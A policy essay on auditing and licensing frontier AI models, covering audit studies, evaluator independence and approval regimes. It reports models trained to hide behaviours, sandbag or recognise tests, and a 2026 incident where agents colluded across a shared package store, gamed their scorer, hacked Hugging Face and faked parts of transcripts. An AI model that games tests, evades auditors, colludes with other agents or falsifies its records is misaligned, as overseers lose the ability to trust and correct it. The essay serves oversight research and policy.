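In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more models, 56 in total (14 × 2 × 2). They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. They trained each behaviour into models in two ways, using either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

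With ordinary conversation the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them needed access to the model's internals. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts that questioned the audited model in unusual ways, such as supplying the first words of its answer or making it write the user's next message. One audited model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When the tool made it write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked there, and the agent worked out the behaviour from that. None of the tools for examining activations helped the agent find this behaviour.

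Tools for examining activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. A technique that changes activations to make a model more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%, because models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued the false leads.

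Unlike the winning teams in the auditing game, the agent in AuditBench never had the training data. The two experiments seem to contradict each other, but they are consistent if the data helped those teams more than access to the model's internals did. The AuditBench results also depend on the investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often ignored useful tools or misread their output. A more capable auditor might do better with the same access.

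The models that are hardest to audit may matter most to regulators. When the researchers taught a behaviour through demonstrations and applied the stronger training against confessing, the tools succeeded 22.2% of the time on average. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Frontier developers also commonly train on example conversations, so an audit that finds no problem is weak evidence that the model has none.

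*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sandbag, or hide an ability by performing below their true level on a test. Sandbagging could lead a regulator to treat a dangerous model as harmless. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. They also gave some models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

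The auditors first had 160 hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, and wrongly identified all three normal models as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly. Fine-tuning was more useful than this small improvement suggests, because training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved normal models too, so the auditors could not be sure that a model that improved had been sandbagging.

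The right to fine-tune a model is valuable to a regulator, who often needs to know what the model can do more than whether it was hiding that ability. Researchers tested fine-tuning on models they had trained to fail unless the prompt contained a password, so it may work less well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

Audits are more successful when a model doesn't try to hide its faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own methods on models the company had trained to sabotage it openly. A person working with an AI auditing agent caught all three saboteurs and accused neither of two harmless models. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but it also shows that an audit's results depend heavily on whether training taught the model to conceal.

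### When a model recognises a test

Most audits rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use. Taylor and colleagues report that frontier models can already recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a low rate of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but raised the concern that the rate might be low because the model had noticed the test.

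Simple arithmetic shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *b* of ordinary tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Its rate of misbehaviour in tests is then:

(1 − *r*) × *b*

If an auditor runs *n* independent tests and sees no misbehaviour, a standard approximation puts the rate in tests below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The auditor can therefore conclude only that:

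*b* < 3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*))

After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1% if the model never recognises a test, 1% if it recognises 90% of them, and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit, and running more of the same tests would not help. The auditor also has no dependable way to measure *r*, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Bad results are more informative than good ones, although a model might also misbehave because it treats the situation as having no real consequences. Auditors can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it detected the test, but this is less reliable if training rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, as OpenAI's accidental grading may have done. Auditors with access to activations can also alter them to try to make the model act as if it were in ordinary use, but the false confessions in AuditBench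 show that such changes can themselves cause misleading behaviour.

A model may behave differently in front of an auditor, and records of ordinary use avoid much of this problem. Transcripts from a developer's internal deployment show what the model did during real work. Scored answers from reinforcement learning show what training rewarded, regardless of how the model behaves during an audit. Both kinds of record can be incomplete, but a regulator has good reason to ask for them even when a developer offers generous access to the model.

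### Would deeper access expose trade secrets?

Developers object that an auditor with deep access could reveal how they build their models. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that activations and gradients could help someone recover internal parameters or even weights. Detailed information about training data could show competitors how a company selects and filters it. An auditor who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Some records, such as transcripts about dangerous pathogens or instructions for getting around a safeguard, could cause harm beyond the company.

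The objection is weaker when a developer uses it to refuse all access beyond the ordinary interface, because that interface already carries some of the same risks. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used such interfaces to work out features of a model, extract its training data and train copies of it. Developers accept these risks with paying customers, and they know far less about most of those customers than they would about an auditor.

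Developers can also give auditors deep access without handing over the model. The auditor can run tests on activations through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything the auditor opens, and access only to what the task requires. They think developers could provide Level 2 access now without significant security risk. They base this partly on practice in other industries and have not tested it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already given UK and US government evaluators details of their safeguards and access to several versions of their filters. More advanced methods, such as secure computing environments that let an auditor analyse data without seeing it, are still awkward to use on large models.

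These safeguards take staff time, which matters more to a small developer than to OpenAI or Google. Auditors will also remember what they have read, whatever safeguards are in place. The objection is therefore strongest for complete data recipes and copies of weights that leave the developer's premises, and a regulator should have a specific reason for requesting either.

The experiments can help narrow what an auditor requests. An auditor checking for discrimination may need only enough outputs. For lie detection, one hidden layer gave most of the benefit on three of the four models, so a developer could reasonably offer that layer first. An auditor looking for a flawed reward could compare scored answers on the developer's computers and take away only totals. OpenAI published such a total, for how often a reward favoured goblins, and it revealed very little about how to build a competing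 model.

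## Who audits, on what terms, and who may publish

The developer often decides who audits it, what the audit covers and what the auditor may publish, so an auditor with deep access can find a serious problem and be unable to disclose it. Brundage and colleagues propose a definition under which an auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models, because weak security or careless internal use can cause harm even if the company never releases a model.

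Four proposed AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, the best that current practice achieves, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

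Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Even a level 2 audit could miss a deliberate lie. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out this kind of assessment and would benefit from more demand for it, but their proposal is more credible because they acknowledge its limits.

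### Commissioning an audit

A regulator, a company's board or the developer itself can commission an audit. Whoever commissions it has to decide nine things, roughly in this order.

| Step | What to decide | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whether to judge the developer against a law, an industry norm or its own policy | The auditor can check only the developer's own policy, and so cannot report that the policy is weak |
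| Scope | Which models, dates and questions to cover | The scope leaves out the cause of the problem that prompted the audit |
| Selection | Whether the developer, its board or a regulator chooses the auditor | The developer can veto members of the team, or has just replaced a critical auditor |
| Payment | Whether the money comes from the developer, a government, a shared fund or the auditor's donors | The auditor earns more from other work for the developer than from the audit |
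| Access | Which models, records and staff the auditor can see | The developer picks the samples, and the auditor cannot test whether they are complete |
| Security | Where the auditor works and what it can take away | Company staff sit in on interviews or watch the auditor's searches |
| Correction and redaction | What the developer can correct or remove, and who settles disagreements | The developer can remove conclusions, or does not have to give reasons |
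| Publication | Who gets the full report, who gets a shorter one, and when | Nothing appears until the developer approves it |
| Follow-up | Who checks the repairs, and when the findings expire | The developer still cites the audit after retraining the model |

The two sides should settle all nine in writing before the work starts. An auditor who has spent weeks on an investigation has a strong reason to accept poor publication terms, because refusing may mean publishing nothing. A regulator who receives an audit that a developer commissioned should ask for the contract as well as the report.

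Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed public example of an outside investigation. Two of the investigators worked for METR, and the third was a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR.

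In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data proving that the break-in worked. ExploitGym's makers estimate that between 30% and 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but agents with impossible tasks found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

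About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flags without completing the exercises. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags, so hundreds collaborated on ways to trick it. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets and ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the transcript check, and the calculated flags would have passed.

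The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They joined in because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. The investigators also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked part of the record, appearing to run one command while running another. All the fakes they found were small and obvious tests. Still, an auditor can no longer assume that a transcript accurately records what an agent did.

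These are substantial findings for six days' work, and the investigators reached them under restrictive terms.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. They covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs, whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training.

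The last two exclusions both mattered. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". On training, a researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The investigators could not pursue this promising lead. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier proposed tracing such behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, though it acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

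The investigators also could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a reasonable precaution with a model that had just helped to hack another company, but a regulator might still want a way to test such a model in a secure environment, because transcripts cannot show what it would do in a different situation.

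OpenAI gave the investigators better access as the work went on. It had planned one two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit it provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors should copy this method because it tests whether a developer's sample is complete without relying on the developer's word.

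They were less independent in how they analysed the material. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. They made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had lied to them. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

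OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They admitted that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

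They deserve credit for this candour, and they stand by their conclusions. But their disclosure shows that when an auditor needs to be invited back, the developer can influence the report even without a right to veto it. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders work inside their offices for longer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access as employees. That month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports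 at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

Reuters reported, however, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control in contract negotiations over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The companies were considering having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

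Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The replies partly confirm the story, because a right to approve a new firm's reports is editorial control, even if Anthropic intends it to be temporary.

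More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter that sets out minimum conditions for evaluators. They want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. They also want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

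Anthropic's first choice, the consulting company Accenture, does not meet that last condition. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluation. Anthropic will pay for it and has had a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. If Anthropic also treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it could approve the reports of a firm that it pays and does other business with. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit organisations that would use their own money, which would at least remove the direct payment.

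The demand for protection from retaliation soon looked well founded. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to evaluators.

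On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research describes its assignment in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, another of the four, specialises in examining the internal workings of models.

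| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded models for undermining safeguards, whether they have tried to, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
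| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs and finding faults from the model's internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

These assignments are more useful to a regulator interested in post-training than METR's July assignment was. METR will be able to sample checkpoints and read records of what the model did during reinforcement learning. Apollo will have relevant training data and records of changes OpenAI made to training. Both should therefore be able to investigate what training encouraged, the subject OpenAI excluded from the earlier investigation.

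Apollo's publication terms are also fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. But it cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

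The access still falls well short of what Altman promised. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could easily deter an employee with a serious concern, especially after the dismissals. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team.

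OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI deserves some credit for starting before any law required it to. But as thezvi notes, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check is a central part of an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it, so a regulator should treat the four projects as useful research on specific questions rather than an audit of the company.

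### What the accord and the state bills add

The six signatories of the White House accord (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is one page long and, as Reuters points out, does not specify how the reviews should work. A signatory could therefore choose a friendly auditor, agree on a narrow scope, keep the report private and still claim to have met the commitment. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord.

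The annual compliance audits that Illinois will require under SB 315 are much firmer. A developer will not be able to postpone an audit until a difficult period has passed, and auditors can check each year whether it has fixed the previous year's faults. But an auditor could truthfully find that a developer followed its own safety framework even if that framework is weak. Illinois officials will also need to check what other business each auditor has with the developer.

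The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, after considering how independent they were of the industry. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers who obtained it would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That protection could have encouraged developers to accept outside scrutiny, but it would also have given them a reason to prefer the most lenient certifier. The attorney general would have had to withdraw the designation of bodies that certified too easily.

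The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and given the public a way to report their misconduct. A register would help officials notice auditors with poor records. It would not require any developer to have an audit, so it would work best alongside an audit requirement like the one in Illinois. According to Fortune (2026), under the FRONTIER Act in Congress, outside experts would judge whether a developer's framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. This would address the weakness of a pure compliance audit.

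None of these measures guarantees that the public will see an auditor's full findings, and they probably should not, because publishing everything could reveal how to get around a safeguard. It is more useful to ask who, apart from the developer, can read the parts withheld from the public.

### Confidentiality and independence

Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets, but a trade secret is often also evidence about risk. OpenAI removed details of how the main model in the Hugging Face breach was trained because it considered them intellectual property. Those details might help explain why the model behaved as it did.

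Financial auditing suggests that this conflict is smaller than it seems. Auditors routinely read a company's confidential records and publish only a short opinion, which the company cannot rewrite. Arthur Andersen had worked inside the energy company Enron as its auditor for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, giving the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and creating a public board to inspect the auditors. Companies' records remained confidential. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, an "auditor of auditors."

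The comparison with financial auditing is limited because AI evaluators don't yet have standards as detailed as those in accounting. They are still working out what to measure, so their published opinions need more explanation and will inevitably reveal more. But the reforms after Enron show that lawmakers can make auditors more independent without making companies' secrets public.

An audit contract could apply the same principle to redaction with a clause like this:

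> The developer has ten working days to identify factual errors and to request the removal of trade secrets, personal data or details that would help an attacker. It must give a reason for each request and may not request the removal of a conclusion. If the auditor disagrees with a request, an expert whom both sides named before the audit decides within five working days. The auditor may state what kind of information is missing and how this affects the conclusions. The regulator receives the full report, including everything removed from the public version. If the developer does not reply in time, the auditor may publish.

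A developer could reasonably ask for more time if the report describes a security flaw that the developer has not yet fixed. It would have a weaker case for keeping the full report from the regulator, which can protect trade secrets by law. If no regulator is entitled to the report, as under the White House accord, the company's independent directors could receive it instead, though they would be slower to act on findings that might hurt the share price.

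## Testing and licensing models before release

A regulator can receive a complete and alarming audit report and still have no power to delay the model's release. A licensing law provides that power by requiring the developer to convince an authority that the model is safe before releasing it. Without such a law, the developer can release a model whose safety is uncertain unless someone shows that it breaks a rule.

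### Who has to prove what

Suppose the law tolerates a certain harmful action in at most 0.1% of a model's tasks, and the only evidence is 500 independent tests in which the model never took that action. By the 3/*n* approximation, officials can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 0.6%. It could be 0.5%, which would break the rule, or 0.01%, which would not. The model stays on the market if the government has to prove a violation, but if the developer has to prove compliance, it must first run about 3,000 tests without a failure.

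Licensing therefore also determines who pays for the missing 2,500 tests. It makes sense for the developer to pay, since it already has the model, the computers and the records. But the developer then produces most of the evidence about its own product, so officials still need a way to check that evidence.

American drug law has used two forms of review before sale. From 1938, a company sent its safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration and could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Since 1962, it has had to wait for the agency's approval and also show that the drug works. An AI licensing law needs to make the same choice about whether a developer can release a model when the regulator hasn't responded. An understaffed regulator will let models through without reviewing them if developers can go ahead, and will delay harmless models if they must wait for approval.

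Officials tend to hear more about dangerous products they approved than about useful ones they delayed, which can make them too cautious. Delaying a frontier model can also reduce safety, because companies use a model's hacking abilities to find and repair flaws in their own software.

### A licence application from start to finish

A law could require approval before the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be more direct, but Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often learn of a model's abilities only after training or even releasing it. A sensible law could require notice for models above a computing threshold, then use a later test of abilities to decide which ones need a full review. The test would also catch a capable distilled model that took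 little computing power to train, provided developers had to test smaller models too.

The developer then submits a file. To let officials connect the model's behaviour with its training, the file should contain at least:

- a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that officials can tell whether the model on sale is the one they approved;
- the data sources and filters, with checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning;
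- every source of reward, with the graders' instructions and a random sample of scored answers;
- every safety test the developer ran, including the ones the model failed;
- faults that staff found during training, and what they did about them;
- the planned safeguards, customers, tools and permissions.

The FTC could demand most of these records too, but the developer could negotiate for months while its model stayed on sale. A license applicant that gives a vague answer delays its own release. This incentive to answer clearly may be the most useful part of a licensing law for a regulator interested in post-training.

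Officials then run their own tests, using questions the developer has not seen and so cannot train the model to answer. They should test the model with and without its filters, since a thief or a clever user may get past them. With agents, they also need to read each step the agent took, because checking only the result can miss mistakes made along the way. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who researches such tests, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process.

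The authority can approve the model, refuse it or impose further requirements. Belfield suggests that these could include more tests, stronger safeguards, or more post-training on different data. More post-training is a powerful remedy, but officials who don't know which reward caused a problem would have to guess how to retrain the model. The law should set a deadline for the decision and require written reasons, which the developer can challenge in court.

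The authority can attach conditions to an approval. It might limit the model to vetted customers for three months, forbid the developer from weakening a filter, or require the developer to report incidents. Conditions suit a model whose risks come mainly from a few abilities or users. They are less useful for models with open weights, because the developer cannot keep a filter in place or withdraw a customer's access once people have downloaded the model.

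A law that covers only release would not cover internal deployment. Requiring approval before training would close that gap, but the model would not exist yet, so officials could judge only plans and forecasts. One compromise is to require approval when staff first give the model access to important systems.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

Soon after an authority approves one version of a model, the developer has a newer one. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, less than two months after offering the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Kwon and Casper's example of an internal system that changes every day suggests how much a system can change between named releases.

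If a review takes *R* days and the developer finishes a new version every *U* days, about *R*/*U* newer versions will exist by the time of the decision. For a model that changes every fortnight, a 30-day review would end with about two newer versions waiting, and a ten-month review, roughly the FDA's target for an ordinary new drug, would end with about 21. Showing that the failure rate for a single harmful action is below 0.1% would take 3,000 tests without a failure for each version, or 78,000 a year at one version a fortnight. Computers could run that many tests, but people could read only a small part of the results.

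A developer facing a slow review might save its changes for a few large releases, which would delay repairs, or it might describe every change as minor. The law therefore has to specify which changes need a new approval. One workable division would be the following.

| Change after approval | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| New wording in a system prompt, or a stricter filter | Keep a dated record and report it every quarter |
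| New fine-tuning examples, or an updated reward model | Repeat a fixed set of tests and send in the results; the authority has five working days to object |
| A new source of reward, new tools or permissions, a weaker filter, or a large rise in test scores | Apply for a new approval |

The FDA sorts changes in drug manufacturing similarly. It must approve major changes first, companies must notify it of moderate ones, and they can list minor ones in an annual report. This works because a drug is usually a fixed substance, and chemists can predict fairly well which changes could affect it. AI developers are much less able to predict what a change in training will do. The reward that caused OpenAI's models to mention goblins so often belonged to a playful style setting, so the company could honestly have put it in the middle row, and a fixed set of safety tests would not have tracked how often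 the models mentioned goblins.

The comparison with drugs fails in other ways too. A drug company seeks approval to treat particular conditions and tests its product on people who have them, while customers use a general model in ways nobody tested. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which a drug cannot do. A drug's risks fall mostly on patients who might benefit from it, whereas a model can harm outsiders, as when agents broke into Hugging Face, which gained nothing from them. Drug approval is therefore a good guide to procedure, such as deadlines and changes after approval, but not to how much confidence a test deserves.

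Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for an alternative in which frontier laws cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This suits frequent updates much better, because officials would examine how a company trains, tests and changes its models and would not have to start again with every version. But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, so an authority might reasonably want some power over individual releases too.

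### Four designs

Belfield's proposal and the first bill below apply to models based on the amount of computing used in training. China's rules depend on the kind of service, and the United States uses a secret test of hacking ability.

| Design | Status | Trigger | What the developer provides | What release depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's staged scheme | Academic proposal | Training above a computing threshold | Notice, later a risk assessment | In its final stage, approval of both training and release |
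| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in September 2025, not passed | More than 10^26 operations | Code, training data, weights and training details, on request | Taking part in tests |
| China's filing regime | In force | Public services able to influence opinion | Safety assessment with sampled data and answers | Acceptance by the authorities |
| US review framework | In use, unpublished | Classified cyber benchmark | Early access to the model | Officially, the developer's own decision |

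Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that developers first be required to notify the government of large training runs. Later, they would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, covering the model's expected abilities, the developer's security and its testing plans. Eventually, a regulator would have to approve the run. Releasing the model would require a separate approval based on independent tests. Governments could enforce these rules by letting only compliant companies assemble the large numbers of chips that frontier training requires.

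The gradual approach lets officials learn before they can refuse a licence, and each stage gives them more information about training than the last. Belfield also expects only a few companies to carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each. That would make review manageable, but the estimate excludes the post-training that follows, which is cheaper and more frequent. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for controlling chips.

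The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, the developer would have to supply the model's code, training data, weights and detailed information about its training. The developer could not deploy the model without complying, and open release would count as deployment.

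The bill does not require a model to pass the tests. Officials would give the developer a report on the risks they found, and a developer that had cooperated could legally release a model that failed every test. The scheme is therefore a compulsory test combined with a very strong information demand, and a licence only in a loose sense. Licensing might come later, because within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements.

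In practice, the department might still be able to block a model. The bill sets no deadline for testing and lets officials ask for whatever is "necessary to carry out the program", so they could delay a release by asking for more. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because it combines a duty to provide information with a penalty. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding, which would make delays more likely.

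The tests would cover loss of control, deception and weapons, as well as serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. Officials can hardly test before release how many jobs a model will eliminate, though they can test whether it deceives its operator.

The fine is at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says this is high enough to stop companies from treating it as a business expense. That seems doubtful for the largest ones. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 2% of its revenue. The government could ask for more, because the bill sets no maximum. A much smaller company could go bankrupt within weeks.

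Congress has not passed the bill, but its approach reappears in a later draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn. One title of that draft has sections headed "obligation to participate" and "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", the same headings that Hawley and Blumenthal used.

China already requires approval for many generative AI services offered to the public. Since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people has had to complete a safety assessment and file with the authorities. Although this is formally a filing requirement, officials can test the service, and the provider needs their acceptance before launch. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they exempt internal deployment, as do most American proposals.

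The current national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of a 2024 technical document that set numerical tests for training data and model answers. In one test, reviewers pick at least 4,000 training records at random, and at least 96% must be free of prohibited content. In another, they ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

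The test of training data allows up to 160 bad records in a sample of 4,000 (4% × 4,000). If 5% of the full collection were bad, the sample would contain about 200 bad records on average and would pass only about once in 500 attempts. The test is therefore good at measuring the overall share of bad records. But in a collection of 10 billion records, a 4% share is 400 million bad records.

The test is also nearly useless for finding rare records. If someone had planted 250 records to teach the model a hidden behaviour, the chance that the sample contained any of them would be about 4,000 × 250 ÷ 10 billion, or one in 10,000. The 2024 document also required an automated check of at least 10% of the data. That check would probably scan about 25 of the planted records, but would flag them only if they resembled content it was designed to detect.

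China's rules cover post-training. The 2024 document required a reviewer to approve each safety-related label that human workers added to the data, and required providers to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. It set no numerical test of which outputs a reward model scores highly. Its list of prohibited content also serves political censorship, because it includes material the state regards as subversive. China has shown that a government can set numerical conditions for approval and apply them to many services, but not that a model which meets them is safe from the failures that worried other governments in 2026.

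### The unpublished US framework

The US framework began with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

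Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company had to withdraw them from the public. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *Trump's shadow AI policy*, an Axios article from June, described the administration's approach as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

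Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it was likely to follow tests already under way. Officials then told a handful of invited companies at a briefing that they would not publish the framework, Semafor later reported. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains that open-source developers were largely absent from the briefing. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or whether developers may share them with other governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

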